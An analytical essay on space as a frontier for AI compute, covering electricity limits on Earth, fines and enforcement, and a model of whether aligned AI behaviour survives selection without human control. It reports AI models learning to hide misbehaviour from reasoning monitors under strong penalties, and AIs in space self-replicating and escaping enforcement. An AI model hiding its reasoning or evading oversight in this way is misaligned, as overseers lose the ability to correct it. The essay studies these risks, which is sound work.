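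| | Power AI uses on Earth | Price of electricity on Earth | Gain from breaking the limit, per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier, no limit | 1,400 GW | 20 cents | – |
| Frontier, no limit | 600 GW | 12 cents | – |
| No frontier, limit of 200 GW | 200 GW | 8 cents | 12 cents |
| Frontier, limit of 200 GW | 200 GW | 8 cents | 4 cents |

Without a limit, the frontier more than halves AI's use of Earth's electricity and lowers the price households pay from 20 cents to 12. If AI became more valuable and companies were willing to pay 50 cents, AI without a frontier would expand to 4,400 gigawatts, more than the world now generates. With the frontier, AI on Earth would stay at 600 gigawatts because all the extra growth would happen in space.

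With a limit, AI uses 200 gigawatts on Earth whether or not there is a frontier, but a frontier reduces the temptation to break the limit. An illegal one-gigawatt data centre running all year would gain about $1.05 billion if companies had nowhere else to build, and about $350 million if they could build in space. As with the Texas cap, companies would also lose less by accepting the limit if they had a frontier.

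How well this works depends first on launch costs. At the Falcon 9's 2010 launch price, launching the hardware would add about 62 cents to each kilowatt-hour it used over five years. That is far more than electricity costs on Earth, so a price ceiling that high would have no effect. At SpaceX's target price for Starship, launching would add only about 2 cents, and the ceiling would depend mostly on the cost of panels, radiators and repairs.

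The ceiling also applies only to things the frontier can replace. An AI on a satellite can answer a question from Ohio, but a robot that repairs roofs in Ohio has to be there. Asteroid metal lowers the price of metal on Earth only if someone can ship it to Earth cheaply.

Another condition is that good places in space remain unowned. Once they are all taken, their owners can charge newcomers more, and in the example the price could rise from 12 cents back to 20. The temptation to break the limit would then be as great as if there had never been a frontier. The shrinking share of undeveloped territory that Moravec describes would therefore also weaken the price ceiling.

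Whoever reaches space first currently has a large advantage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars governments from claiming territory in space, but a 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract there. An agreement that divided space in advance could reserve some of it for later. It would have to divide space by territory or by fixed shares, because giving each individual a share would reward whoever made the most copies. Giving AIs space and keeping Earth for humans is a division by territory, so AIs that copied themselves would crowd only their own part, as long as the boundary held.

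The boundary would have to protect Earth's sunlight as well as its land, because solar collectors closer to the Sun could leave Earth dark without anyone landing on it. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post about taking the Sun apart for its material, predicted that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. They would need the Sun for that, but it is also the richest resource within reach of AIs in space.

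### Enforcing a limit on Earth

A limit on electricity or hardware on Earth would also restrict AIs arriving from space. A company could transmit a million AIs from orbit, but it couldn't run more of them than the limit allowed. Inspectors could watch power stations and chip deliveries, as they could for Hanson's emulations, without intercepting transmissions.

Inspectors would still miss some violations. If they found one illegal data centre in four, a fine would have to exceed four times the gain to deter a company that cared only about profit. In the example, the fine for a gigawatt would have to exceed about $4.2 billion without a frontier and $1.4 billion with one.

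An enormous fine for breaking a limit can backfire. Lo and Zhao find that when humans judge AI behaviour imperfectly, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A frontier that reduced the gain from breaking a limit would let governments rely on moderate penalties, which is probably its most useful contribution to keeping Earth for humans.

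Space could weaken enforcement in another way, because AIs that grew powerful there might no longer fear any penalty people could impose.

### Whether good conduct lasts without control

In Lo and Zhao's model of what might happen then, each AI instance either spends a share c of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on producing more instances. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Instances with the same design form a lineage, and the lineages that grow fastest over many generations take over. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

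Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But each generation has a probability p of suffering a shock, such as a fault in software that all the lineage's instances share. Humans can then restore some of the instances, and they restore an aligned one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A lineage that has helped humans therefore recovers better from shocks.

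AIs may also be able to restore themselves. If H is their capacity to do so, as a fraction of the human capacity, and humans offer no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The table applies the formula to a shock in 2% of generations, a value Lo and Zhao use in one of their illustrations. The 5% cost of helping humans is an assumption made for this example.

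| How often humans restore the right instances | AIs' capacity to restore themselves, compared with humans' | Share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always | None | 40% |
| 90% of the time | None | 28% |
| 90% of the time | 20% | 3% |
| 90% of the time | 25% | None |

Good conduct disappears long before AIs can repair themselves as well as humans can repair them. It also tends to fade if the AI population grows so large that each AI gets little human help, or if people stop checking which systems deserve help. Lo and Zhao expect some people to stop, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it, including those who don't check.

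A self-sufficient AI settlement in space would change the model's quantities in the wrong direction. AIs with their own factories there could restore themselves, people on Earth could do little to help them, and the AIs' conduct would be harder to observe. The same applies to Moravec's orphaned space stations, which no longer need human customers or supervisors.

Lo and Zhao find that restrictions can establish aligned behaviour, but that it gradually erodes after the restrictions end unless humans keep rewarding it. AIs that behaved well while people controlled their hardware might therefore behave differently after decades of independence in space. To maintain a home limit, people would need to keep some way of enforcing it or keep rewarding AIs for respecting it.

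These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured how often shocks occur or how much aligned behaviour disadvantages a lineage, and the model doesn't include AIs' intentions. It also assumes that lineages behave differently, so it doesn't cover the almost universal restraint that Shulman and Bostrom proposed building into digital minds. Moravec thought that AIs in space would keep a rarely changed "constitution", and that a reputation for decency would be valuable to very long-lived minds. But a reputation matters most among those who can trade with or harm one another, and people on Earth might be unable to trade with AIs in space or harm them.

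Rewards in normal times are the more hopeful part of the model. If humans reward the right instances 90% of the time and helping uses 5% of an instance's normal resources, a reward worth just over 6% of those resources makes fully aligned behaviour the best strategy. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours this behaviour even in lineages that can restore themselves.

But people could afford such rewards only while the AI economy was small relative to Earth's. If the economy in space were a thousand times the size of Earth's, rewarding all of it at this rate would cost more than fifty times Earth's output. People could pay that only if they owned a large part of what AIs built in space. Moravec described a proposal by the engineer James Albus to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries, and such trusts could also own companies in space. But according to The Futurist's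 review of *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected people to own the robot companies "only nominally". Shares in a distant factory would be worth something only as long as the AIs running it kept paying dividends.
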